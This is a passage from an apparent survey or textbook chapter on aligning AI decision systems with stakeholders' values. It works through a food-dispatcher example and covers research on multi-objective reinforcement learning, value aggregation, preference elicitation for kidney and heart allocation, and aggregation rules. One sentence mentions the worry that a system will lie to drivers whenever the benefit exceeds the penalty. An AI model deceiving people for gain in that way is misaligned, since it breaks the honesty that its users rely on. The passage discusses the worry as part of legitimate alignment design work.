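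A strict order needs no exchange rate between the values, so it avoids the problem of units. The drawback, as with strict priority for safety, is that a tiny difference in a higher-ranked value can outweigh a large difference in a lower-ranked one. Suppose a new policy scored 9 for efficiency and 8.9 for equity. A dispatcher that put equity first would still follow the "Need first" policy, giving up 6 points of efficiency to gain 0.1 of equity.

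Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, use a weighted sum to get a similar kind of priority. They first define the moral values and what counts as behaving in line with them, and then design the environment in which the agent learns. The agent receives an ethical reward in addition to the reward for its task. In this construction, called an ethical embedding, the designer gives the ethical reward enough weight that every policy with the highest combined reward is ethical.

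The food example can treat efficiency as the dispatcher's own task and equity as the moral value, with only the highest-equity policy counted as ethical. If the ethical weight is k, the combined scores are 9 + 2k for Shortest route, 3 + 9k for Need first and 7 + 6k for Rotation. Need first overtakes Shortest route when k exceeds about 0.86 and Rotation when k exceeds 4/3, so it scores highest at any weight above 4/3. At exactly 4/3, Rotation ties with Need first and the dispatcher might learn either.

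This partly answers the earlier worry that a system will lie whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty. In an environment with a limited set of policies, the benefit of behaving badly has a maximum, and the designer can set the weight high enough that the penalty exceeds it.

The right weight depends on the environment. If the policy that scores 9 and 8.9 became available, k would have to exceed 60 for the Need first policy to win again. A dispatcher trained with a weight of 2 would switch to the new policy. Most people would probably welcome the switch, but it shows that the guarantee can lapse when the options change. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, so a system that has not finished learning may fall short of it. Finally, the guarantee takes the ethical scores as given.

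Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues develop the approach for several moral values at once in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. A single ethical reward can't show when those values conflict. For example, a dispatcher might have to choose between equity and its drivers' safety, and a high weight on ethics as a whole doesn't determine which should take priority.

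### Learning value systems from people's choices

So far, the designer has supplied all the scores and weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues try to learn both from pairwise comparisons, where people judge which of two options is better but not by how much. Each person compares two courses of action and states which serves each value better and which they prefer overall. The judgements about each value show what people think it requires, and the overall preferences show how much weight they give it. The overall preferences should also help estimate the sizes of the scores, because these preferences depend on how much of one value makes up for a loss of another.

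The method assumes that people in a society nearly agree on what each value requires but differ in how important they find it. The researchers give medicine as an example of a field with such agreement. They therefore learn one grounding for everybody and sort people into groups, each with its own weights. It works roughly as follows:

1. A separate neural network for each value assigns a reward to each action. Training adjusts the networks so that the course of action people judged better on that value tends to get the higher total.
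2. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's overall preferences.
3. It adjusts the weights and the networks to fit the new groups, and then assigns people again.
4. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that can follow any set of weights. It regularly collects new comparisons of what this policy does and returns to step 2.

More groups can fit people's preferences more closely, but a long list of nearly identical groups is not much use. The program therefore balances predicting each person's choices against keeping the groups distinct.

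Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in two simulated settings. In the first, firefighters putting out a fire and rescuing people from a building weigh professionalism, which favours best practice, against proximity, which favours saving lives at all costs. The researchers created 15 people for this setting, three for each of five value systems. In the second, a car drives through a grid of roads, and 28 people with 14 value systems weigh reaching the destination against pedestrians' safety and a comfortable ride. The researchers ran each method ten times in each setting and checked it on comparisons kept out of the initial training data.

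In the firefighter test, the learned groups correctly predicted 96.8% of people's overall preferences on average, against 92.2% for an existing method that doesn't learn groups as it goes. The new method found four groups in eight of the ten runs and five in the other two, so it usually merged two of the five true value systems. In the driving test, it was 90.8% accurate, against 89.0% for the existing method, and represented the 14 value systems with four to six groups. The improvement was larger in learning what the values require. The learned safety scores matched people's judgements in 88.3% of comparisons, up from 75.0%, though the comfort scores matched in only 74.8%.

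The new comparisons in step 4 were very important. An earlier version of the method, without them, predicted 91.5% of overall preferences in the firefighter test, but policies trained on its scores were incompetent. The scores ranked the kinds of behaviour in the original data fairly well but were a poor guide to what to do, which a designer who checked only the predictions would have missed.

The results are encouraging, but the simulated people suited the method almost perfectly. They shared one true grounding and formed their preferences by weighted sums. The researchers also chose only value systems whose best behaviour a weighted sum can reach, so neither society included anyone like a person who favours Rotation when it scores 6 and 5. Even then, fewer than half of the groups' policies in the firefighter test achieved one of the best possible trade-offs exactly, although most came close.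 The researchers leave for future work value systems that aren't weighted sums and those that change with context, though real stakeholders may well have both kinds.

### Merging value systems

Separate groups are useful when each group can have its own system. The food dispatcher has to serve all its stakeholders at once, so somebody needs to turn their value systems into one. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, do this by looking for the value system with the smallest total distance from everyone's own. For a single number, such as the weight on efficiency, the distance is:

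D_p(x) = [Σ_i c_i × |x_i − x|^p]^(1/p)

Here x_i is the number that person i favours, c_i is that person's influence and x is the merged number, chosen to make D_p as small as possible. The parameter p controls how much large disagreements count. When p is 1, two people at a distance of 0.1 from x count as much as one person at 0.2. A higher p gives more weight to people further from x, and when p is infinite, only the largest distance matters. The method first merges people's readings of the values and then, separately, the importance they give to each value.

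Suppose the nearby charities and the drivers each put a weight of 0.8 on efficiency, while the remote charities put 0.2 on it. With equal influence, the results are:

| p | Merged weight on efficiency | How it relates to the three weights | Chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Median | Shortest route |
| 2 | 0.6 | Mean | Rotation |
| ∞ | 0.5 | Halfway between the extremes | Rotation |

Using its own weights, no group would choose Rotation. A weight of 0.8 selects Shortest route, and a weight of 0.2 selects Need first. But Rotation ranks second at both weights, so it looks like a sensible compromise.

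Lera-Leri and colleagues follow earlier work in calling p = 1 the utilitarian solution, which they say maximises total welfare. The name is misleading because the calculation finds a median of people's views about values and uses no information about their welfare. Suppose Shortest route gave the remote charities a utility of −20 instead of 1. The total utility of the three groups would fall from 18 to −3, and a utilitarian would choose something else. The median weight would still be 0.8, because two of the three groups still favour it. Shortest route happens to have the highest total utility in the original example, but the merging method does not calculate that total.

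Their name for p = ∞, "egalitarian", has a similar problem. They connect it with the philosopher John Rawls and his concern for the worst-off member of society. But p = ∞ favours the person whose views lie furthest from the result, who may be a well-off donor with unusual opinions. The familiar rules for combining people's utilities, such as taking the sum, the product or the minimum, use different information and can give different answers.

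Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, also use the utilitarian label, but they note that p = 1 gives a median, which outliers hardly affect. They think this suits a population with fairly similar views, or an organiser who has reason to discount a few extreme ones. A high p gives minorities more influence but may produce a result that most people don't share.

#### The European Values Study

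Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on data from the European Values Study, a large survey. They treated each of 34 countries as one member of a society and considered two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's weight on religiosity was the share of its people who consider religion important in their lives, and the rest of the weight went to permissiveness. This is a crude measure, and the researchers offer the exercise as an illustration of the method. The merged weights on religiosity in the 2024 paper were:

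| p | Countries have equal influence | Influence depends on population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When a country's influence depends on its population, large countries such as Germany, France and Britain shift the result towards permissiveness at p = 1. At p = 3, religiosity ranks higher. The choice of p can therefore reverse the order of the two values even if people's views stay the same.

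The figures for individual countries, listed in the 2022 paper, make the results look even more fragile. With equal influence and p = 1, religiosity seems to win narrowly, though the method could just as well have put permissiveness first. Seventeen countries have weights below one half and 17 have weights above it, so any merged weight between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 minimizes the total distance. At p = ∞, the result of 0.58 is the midpoint between Czechia's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94. The other 32 countries could all change their views within that range without changing the result, and population has no effect.

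The merged readings of the values also changed with p. They were based on answers to whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, with positive numbers meaning approval. With influence weighted by population and p = 1, the merged judgement was 0.007 for religious people and 0.187 for non-religious people. At p = ∞, both were negative, at −0.148 and −0.077. A system that took its values from this procedure could therefore approve or disapprove depending on a parameter that most stakeholders would not know about.

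#### The Participatory Value Evaluation

The 2024 paper adds a case closer to the decisions a local authority might give to an AI system. In 2020, a consultation called a Participatory Value Evaluation gathered the views of residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, on energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six policies and wrote their reasons. From these responses, researchers estimated the value systems of 795 people, including which values each person connected with each policy and how they ranked five values.

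At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and the protection of nature and landscape tied for first place, ahead of leadership, cooperation and self-determination, which tied with one another. For every p tested from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. At p = ∞, all five values tied for third place. One would expect this from a large and varied group, because if one person ranks a value first and another ranks it last, the midpoint is third.

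Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between any person's ranking of a value and the merged ranking from three places to two, while the average gap rose by only about 8%. On those figures alone, the change seems to protect people with unusual views with little loss in average fit. But the figures don't measure whether the merged ranking gives a decision-maker any guidance, and it gives none if every value ties.

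The differences between connections also disappeared at both extremes of p when the researchers merged people's answers about which values were relevant to which policies. For each pair, a person's answer was 1 if they considered the value relevant to the policy and 0 if not. The most common connection, made by 45.2% of people, was between leadership and the policy under which the municipality takes charge. Since no connection had a majority, p = 1 gave 0 for every pair, as if no value mattered to any policy. At p = ∞, every pair got 0.5. Only the mean, at p = 2, preserved the differences, because it equals the share of people who made each connection.

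Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the merged result changes with p before choosing p, because the same p can be close to one extreme for some data and close to the other for different data. Plotting is a reasonable way to understand the method, but it also lets decision-makers see which p gives the answer they wanted. It would be safer to agree on a principle for choosing p before looking at the results.

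#### When people read a value in opposite ways

Merging value systems can fail even when everyone agrees on which value matters most. Abia and colleagues imagine two people who both put security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. The merged system will also put security first, but its interpretation of security will lie somewhere between theirs and may satisfy neither.

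To get around this, they suggest leaving a value out of the merged system if people interpret it too differently, splitting it into two values, such as public security and private security, or accepting several agreements instead of one. Splitting seems most promising when people disagree because one word covers two concerns. It would help the charities that disagree about equity, because the dispatcher could score equal deliveries and equal food per person separately. The stakeholders would still have to decide how much each should count.

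Abia and colleagues also propose measuring the distance between value systems by the decisions they lead to. In the food example, efficiency weights of 0.7 and 0.9 are 0.2 apart but both select Shortest route, while 0.6 and 0.7 are only 0.1 apart and select different policies. A method that compares decisions would treat 0.7 and 0.9 as equivalent, at least for this choice. Nobody had built such a method when they wrote, and they expect it to work best when there are few possible actions.

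### Is a sum of values just another score for outcomes?

A weighted sum of values is itself a utility function, so this design may not differ from a consequentialist one.

There is a strong case that combining scores for several values into one reward is no different from using an ordinary reward. An agent would learn the same behaviour if someone had written the combined reward by hand without thinking about values. As with a hand-written reward, the agent may sacrifice any value the designer left out, and it will accept a loss in one included value for a large enough gain in another. With weights of 0.6 for efficiency and 0.4 for equity, a 2-point gain in efficiency offsets a 3-point loss in equity, regardless of who bears the loss.

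Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, who build such systems, describe their view of values as consequentialist. They say that most similar work follows a form of utilitarianism that treats values as different perspectives on how good an action is. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, likewise argues that using reward to teach ethics tends to fit consequentialism. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether a system that learns from reward can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to one number. They suggest that if it can't, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning.

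Value-based designs arguably differ from consequentialist ones because their rewards can depend on the action as well as its result, as in the earlier case of lying to a driver. In the firefighter test, a designer could reward best practice under the value of professionalism, even when a shortcut would have led to the same outcome. A consequentialist could reply that the shortcut is part of the outcome. But if outcomes include everything the system does, almost any design counts as consequentialist and the label is not very informative.

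A value-based design also doesn't have to add up its scores. It can set a minimum score for equity, which can select the Rotation policy (scores 6 and 5) even though no weighted sum can. This limitation comes from the weighted sum, since other formulas that produce a single number can also select Rotation. For example, multiplying the two scores gives Rotation 30, Need first 27 and Shortest route 18.

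Dargasz proposes a design that moves further away from adding values together. Her example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it might knock people into dangerous water or come across someone already drowning. A person or group corrects the robot's behaviour case by case. From these corrections it learns rules that connect facts to obligations, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them", and an order of priority for when it can't meet every obligation. It doesn't weigh rescues against deliveries. However, a robot that has learned to put rescue first might push one person off the bridge to save another, and Dargasz thinks this could be justified. So even when obligations are kept separate, whether the robot protects the person on the bridge depends on the priorities it has learned.

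The first answer seems right for a finished system with fixed weights, because its behaviour depends only on the total. But separate scores affect what people can find out and change. If a remote charity objects to Shortest route, it can use the separate scores to ask whether the designer has overrated the policy's equity or given equity too little weight, and these complaints need different remedies. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues train a policy that can follow any set of weights, so the operator of a similar system could change the weights without training it again. The charity gets none of these benefits if the operator shows it only the total.

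## Choosing the stakeholders and learning their preferences

To get the food dispatcher's utilities, scores and weights from stakeholders, a builder has to decide whose preferences to collect, how much each person's should count and what to ask.

### Who has a say

The people a system affects, the people its designers consult, and the people who label its training data may be three different groups. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public. They add that stakeholders typically don't label the training data; the annotators are often people doing small paid tasks online. Every decision the dispatcher makes affects the people who eat the food, but its designer might consult only the charities' managers. If the dispatcher learned from past deliveries, its labels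 would come from whichever employees had been on duty.

In a weighted sum of utilities, Σ_i w_i × u_i, leaving a group out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Suppose the people who eat the food have the invented utilities below, and that all the numbers are comparable:

| Policy | Total for the original three groups | People who eat the food | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 18 | 2 | 20 |
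| Need first | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Rotation | 17 | 4 | 21 |

Including them moves "Need first" from last place to first. If the designer leaves them out, their interests count only as far as other people's preferences reflect them.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, faced the same choice in a real project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. They consulted its staff, donors, volunteers and the charities, but not the charities' clients. They reasoned that clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them and that charity staff could speak for them. The non-profit also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons.

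These reasons are understandable, but the same study gives grounds to doubt that one group can speak for another. The non-profit's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave the charities' needs as much weight as travel time. One employee wondered whether the staff had been hearing mainly from people who complained. If the non-profit's staff could misjudge volunteers they worked with, charity staff could misjudge their clients too.

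An open invitation also leaves people out. Lee and colleagues recruited donors, volunteers and charities by email and took replies in the order they arrived. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers planned to recruit more widely next time.

### Unequal weights

The simplest approach is to give everyone the same weight. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, call this anonymity. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that equal weighting always suits AI, because a system may affect some people much more than others. Designers can argue for unequal weights on at least four grounds.

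One way to weight stakeholders is by how much each has at stake. A charity that gets all its food from donations has more to lose than the supermarket that gives the food away. But if the utilities already show how much each group gains or loses, weighting by stake counts the same thing twice. Weighting by stake makes more sense when the system collects rankings, which don't show the size of a gain. Even then, someone has to measure each group's stake, and every group has a reason to claim that its own is large.

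Votes can also be weighted by expertise. Lee and colleagues asked participants how to divide the voting power, and on average they gave 46% to the non-profit's staff, 24% to charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Thirteen of the 15 who answered gave the staff the most, because the staff ran the operation and knew the whole system. Out of 100 votes, each of the three employees had about 15 and each of the eight charities had 3.

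The objection is that knowing the facts doesn't make someone a better judge of values. A dispatcher knows which roads are slow, but not necessarily how much a long drive matters compared with an empty food bank. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, similarly doubt that medical training helps much in deciding how important it is that a patient has small children. A designer can often separate facts from values by having experts explain the likely results and letting everyone judge them.

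People who must carry out a decision, or answer for it, may also deserve more say. Almost all participants in the food study gave donors the least weight (or tied for least), including the donors themselves, because donors have no further role once the food leaves their doors. However, those responsible for a system usually have power over it already. For this reason, Bachmann and colleagues don't count whoever controls the AI system as a stakeholder. In the food study, by contrast, the non-profit's staff had the largest share of the votes, and a human dispatcher made the final choice from the twelve highest-ranked charities.

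Finally, a designer might give more weight to vulnerable groups, such as remote charities whose clients can't get food elsewhere. Doubling these charities' votes would give them more influence over every question, including drivers' safety, and they could still lose the vote on deliveries. If the aggregation rule already favours whoever is worst off, extra votes would also count their vulnerability twice. A welfare floor would protect their deliveries more directly.

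The choice of weights also needs a justification. In the food study, people the researchers had already recruited chose the weights, so the clients had no say in this choice either. Bachmann and colleagues suggest leaving such questions to a deliberative council with expert advisers, though someone must then choose the council. Stakeholders may not need to agree on an exact weight. In the original dispatcher example, they only need to agree on whether the remote charities' weight should be above or below 1.5, where the winning policy changes.

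### Whether consultation changes anything

A designer can consult people without letting them affect the result. Bachmann and colleagues describe an AI system as a function:

f(X, P_1, …, P_n) = Y

X is the case the system faces, P_i is what stakeholder i says she prefers, and Y is the output. If Y always equals f(X), the output when no preferences are supplied, then consulting stakeholders has no effect, and the system still treats them equally because it ignores all their preferences.

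Even a system that uses everyone's input can leave one group without influence. In the earlier example of merging three groups' weights on efficiency, the median is 0.8 whatever weight the remote charities give it. That may be acceptable for a single decision, since any majority vote has losers, but it is harder to defend if the same group loses every week. Bachmann and colleagues recommend checking for this over a long series of decisions.

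They also borrow several tests from social choice theory. Participation requires that nobody does worse by stating her preferences than by staying silent. A dispatcher would fail this test if a charity said it could manage with fewer deliveries and then received fewer than if it had said nothing. Unanimity forbids the system from picking an output when everyone prefers another available one. Pareto efficiency also rules out an output if someone prefers an available alternative and nobody prefers the original.

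Few AI systems would pass such tests every time, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often they fail. One practical check is to run the system with and without the stakeholders' preferences. If all the stakeholders prefer the output produced without their preferences, something has gone wrong. A difference between the two outputs alone proves little, because many AI systems answer the same question differently each time.

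### Stated scores and choices between cases

The most direct way to learn preferences is to ask people to score each factor, for instance by giving a charity up to 30 points for poverty in its area and subtracting points for a long drive. These scores are easy to inspect, but people may not foresee the decisions that result. The main alternative is to infer the scores from how people choose between pairs of cases.

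A common method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each case a score S, often a weighted sum of its features, and assumes that people usually choose the higher score but sometimes don't:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

Suppose one driver's model subtracts 1 point for every 10 minutes of driving and adds half a point for every 10 percentage points of poverty. A charity 30 minutes away with 40% poverty scores −3 + 2 = −1. One 10 minutes away with 10% poverty scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The model predicts that the driver will choose the farther charity about 38% of the time. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that make the driver's actual choices most probable.

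Lee and colleagues tried both approaches with 23 participants. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two made-up charities should get a donation, based on eight factors, including travel time, poverty and the time since the last donation. The researchers fitted a model closely related to Bradley–Terry to each person's answers. Fifteen participants then wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their fitted models.

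On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models predicted 83% of people's answers on average and the written rules 78%. This test favours the fitted models because they had been fitted to the same kind of question and were often more recent than the rules. Ten of the 15 people thought their fitted model represented them better, and five preferred their own rules. One charity worker chose his rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers, against 90% for the fitted model. He believed policy should follow from principles, so he trusted the rules where they disagreed with the model.

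Some people's answers also depended on how they were asked. One employee thought about daily operations when she compared cases and gave priority to short drives, but when she wrote rules she thought about ideals and gave priority to low incomes and high poverty. Neither set of answers is obviously her real preference, though she eventually chose the model fitted to her comparisons.

Using both methods at least gives people a chance to notice such conflicts. One volunteer had favoured large charities in some comparisons and small ones in others, decided while writing the rules that size shouldn't matter, and then checked this view against new cases. In this process, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, people adjust their judgements and principles until they fit together. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational version of it.

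In the finished system, all 23 models rank the available charities, each charity earns points for its place in every ranking, and the points count according to each group's share of the votes. Lee and colleagues tested it on records of 1,760 donations from 2018:

| Measure | Human dispatchers | Participants' system |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per charity | 2 | 4 |
| Gini index of inequality (0 = equal, 100 = one charity gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
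| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Equity improved without longer drives, probably because the dispatchers had often chosen whatever was convenient or came to mind, which left room to improve both equity and drive length. The real gain might be smaller, since the simulation included only some of the practical limits dispatchers faced. The researchers also didn't compare the system with a formula written by a designer alone, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from consulting people.

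### From comparing patients to comparing outcomes

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. Software finds the swaps, and sometimes several sets would help the same number of patients. Freedman and colleagues asked the public how to choose between these sets. First, 100 people recruited online each named four patient attributes that should count and four that shouldn't. The researchers kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then each compared every pair of eight patient profiles, making 28 choices.

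A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other serious illness won 94.0% of comparisons, while a 70-year-old who had drunk heavily before diagnosis and had skin cancer in remission won 6.4%. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each profile, with the best profile at 1. The second-ranked profile, a 30-year-old light drinker with skin cancer in remission, scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the best profile over this one about 81% of the time. This does not mean that they think saving the first patient is four times as important, because people can agree almost unanimously on which profile they prefer even when they see only a small difference.

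The researchers used the scores only to break ties, partly because nobody had compared, say, two patients of one kind with three of another. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the highest-scoring set of that size. In five-year simulations, it matched about 62% of patients, the same as the ordinary method, but it matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst. Nearly all the effect was on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Evenly spaced scores in the same order gave almost the same results, so the sizes of the scores hardly mattered. They would matter more if the program could accept fewer transplants in order to match higher-scoring patients.

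Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object to asking about individual patients at all, because a person who says that the sickest patient should go first may not realise how that rule would affect survival over several years. Their participants instead compared the results of whole policies, described by six measures such as deaths on the waiting list. However, someone who thinks it wrong to rank patients by their drinking, whatever the results, can't express this as a preference about those measures.

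#### How the method picks its questions

The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures, and it chooses each question based on the answers so far. The food dispatcher is a simpler case, with only one unknown weight. At first, a stakeholder's weight on efficiency could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If she prefers Rotation to Shortest route, the weight must be below 0.67. If she also prefers Rotation to Need first, it must be above 0.43. The method then takes a central value, such as 0.55, and creates two options that would be equally good at that weight. One might have 4.5 more points for efficiency than the other and 5.5 fewer for equity. Either choice rules out about half the remaining range.

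With six measures, each answer cuts away part of a many-sided region of possible weights, so mathematicians call this a cutting-plane method. It works quickly at first but can stall, so after 30 questions Zilberstein and colleagues switch to a second stage, called sieving. This stage starts with millions of hypothetical outcomes spread across every possible balance of the six measures. The outcome a person likes best has the same proportions as her weights, so finding her favourite reveals them. She sorts a small random sample by comparing pairs. The program then discards every outcome that, given her answers, can't beat the current favourite, and the process repeats until few are left.

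The fitted weights are guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the person's true weights, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets after each is scaled to a length of 1. The estimate of her utility for any outcome on the same scale is then off by at most 0.05. Both results assume that her utility is a weighted sum and that she answers every question correctly.

The researchers invited members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished, 14 of them with doctorates, after an average of about 40 questions each. The researchers excluded another 22 who gave up after about 8 questions on average. Those who finished then each answered ten random questions as a check, and the fitted utilities predicted 75.8% of the answers. Some of the wrong predictions involved near ties. But if the guarantee had applied, no answer should have contradicted the fitted utility by more than about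 0.07, and nearly 9% did so by more than 0.1, so some answers didn't come from a fixed weighted sum.

More flexible models did no better. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers gave these participants' answers and explanations to three language models. The best result was 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sums.

#### Averaging the participants

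To combine the participants, Zilberstein and colleagues take the mean of their weights, with û_i as the weights of participant i and m as the number of participants:

ū = (1/m) × Σ_i û_i

The policy that scores best on these mean weights also has the highest total utility across the participants, as long as everyone's weights have the same length. That condition is itself a way of comparing scales between people. The average is also as accurate as the individual weights. With each person's weights rescaled to add up to 1, the results were:

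| Measure | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year of joining the list | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

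Participants disagreed strongly on some points, which the mean does not show. For patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a few participants must have cared about them far more than the rest did.

The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average utility and simulated it on US records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility that a planner with perfect foresight could have achieved, while the policy in use in the United States achieved 66%. The US policy was bound to score lower because it wasn't designed to maximise the elicited utility. A simple rule that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't require 26 people's detailed weights. However, the trained policy raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities to 66.2%,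 from 60.8% under the simple rule.

### Answers that change between sessions

These methods assume that a person would give much the same answers next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions and included the same six pairs of patients, with the order changed to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

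Individuals almost never changed their minds about pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, people gave their own most common answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Of the 52 people, 5 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They were least consistent when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

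Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, simple linear models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 82.7% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 77.7%. Some of the disagreement arises because each model is fitted to few answers, since even models of an artificial participant who followed fixed rules agreed only 89.3% of the time. Still, a designer who held only one session with each person could easily mistake a temporary change in someone's answers for a difference between stakeholders.

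Inconsistency on close calls matters a great deal to the patient who doesn't get the kidney, even if the person answering barely prefers one patient to the other. It also causes trouble for methods that choose each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the dispatcher's stakeholder has a true efficiency weight of 0.5 but answers the question designed around 0.55 incorrectly. A method that treats every answer as correct will then search only between 0.55 and 0.67, and more questions will narrow that range without ever bringing it back to 0.5. Questions chosen to split the remaining range are also close calls by design, so people answer them least reliably.

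The transplant method allows for small errors, and in simulations it handled them better than its closest rival. With the largest errors the researchers tested, its weights were still off by up to about 0.35, compared with a target of 0.05. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) likewise concludes that the benefit of choosing questions adaptively depends on how much people's answers vary and on whether the assumed model fits them.

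Designers can detect the problem by repeating some questions on different days. Answers that switch back and forth suggest noise, while a lasting switch suggests that the person has changed her mind. If she has, her later answers should probably count for more. Designers can also let people say that a pair is too close to call, as Zilberstein and colleagues did, or fit the weights separately to each session and check whether the system's decisions change.

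### Features missing from the list

People can only express preferences about the features a designer shows them. In the kidney study, 18 people answering an open question said that a patient's dependants should count, but this attribute came fourth and the researchers kept only the top three. The eight profiles therefore never mentioned dependants, and the 8,092 choices could not show whether anyone cared about them. Freedman and colleagues suspected that more people would have accepted criminal record as a factor if asked about it directly rather than in an open question. They had also given age as an example, which probably helped age come first.

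Lee and colleagues took their factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders, keeping only the factors with reliable data. They left out the type of organisation, such as a shelter or a food pantry, in case it led participants to make biased assumptions about clients' race, sex or age.

If the cases vary in a feature the model omits, the model will keep mispredicting one kind of case even though the person answers consistently. The missing feature can also distort other weights. Suppose drivers choose nearby charities because those stay open later. In a model that includes distance but not opening hours, this preference will appear as a dislike of driving, and a remote charity that extended its hours would not score any higher.

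Designers can begin with open questions, invite people to explain their choices and look for reasons that the model can't represent. They can also allow for knowledge that nobody listed. One employee in the food study liked having a person make the final choice because a computer would never have the information that someone at a certain charity loves peaches and makes peach pies.

### Uninformed and adapted preferences

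Stable answers can still be a poor guide. Participants in the kidney study had to weigh skin cancer in remission without being told how such patients usually fare, and the average participant finished all 28 choices in about seven minutes. Somebody who wrongly believes that the cancer will probably return may give the same answer every day, so repeating the question won't reveal the mistake. A designer can find it by giving some participants the medical facts and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Freedman and colleagues say that whoever makes these judgements in practice should be able to get expert advice. Bachmann and colleagues suggest councils or similar processes in which people learn about a subject and debate it before stating their preferences.

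Preferences that have adapted to hardship are harder to correct. People who have gone without something for years may stop wanting it or come to regard very little as enough. Suppose the remote charities have grown used to rare deliveries, and report a utility of 6 for Shortest route and 7 for Need first, where the original table had 1 and 7. Need first would then beat Shortest route only if their weight exceeded 9, rather than 1.5. Giving them more say hardly helps, because they now report only a slight preference for Need first.

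Their answers would be consistent and easy to predict, so a good fit shouldn't reassure the designer. A better test compares stated preferences with a separate measure of how people are doing, such as how often a charity's clients go without a meal. If the worst-served charities are as satisfied as the best-served ones, the designer has reason to look further.

One response is to base part of the utility on such measures, whatever people report. This protects people who expect too little, but it also overrides people who have considered the alternatives and are content. The data may not show which group someone belongs to. It is more respectful to let people try the alternative and then ask them again. For example, the dispatcher could follow Need first for two months and then ask the remote charities how they would feel about going back.

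## Putting utilities on one scale and choosing a rule to combine them

The food dispatcher's builder has utilities for three groups and needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one choice. The utilitarian sum picks the policy with the highest total utility. The Nash product multiplies the groups' utilities, measured from an agreed zero point, and picks the policy with the highest result. Maximin picks the policy whose worst-off group has the highest utility. These rules combine how well each policy serves people, whereas the distance methods described earlier merged people's views about values.

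| Policy | Nearby charities | Remote charities | Drivers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 9 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 72 | 1 |
| Need first | 4 | 7 | 4 | 15 | 112 | 4 |
| Rotation | 7 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 147 | 3 |

Shortest route is best by the sum, Rotation by the product and Need first by maximin, so people who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about where to send the vans.

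### What each rule has to compare

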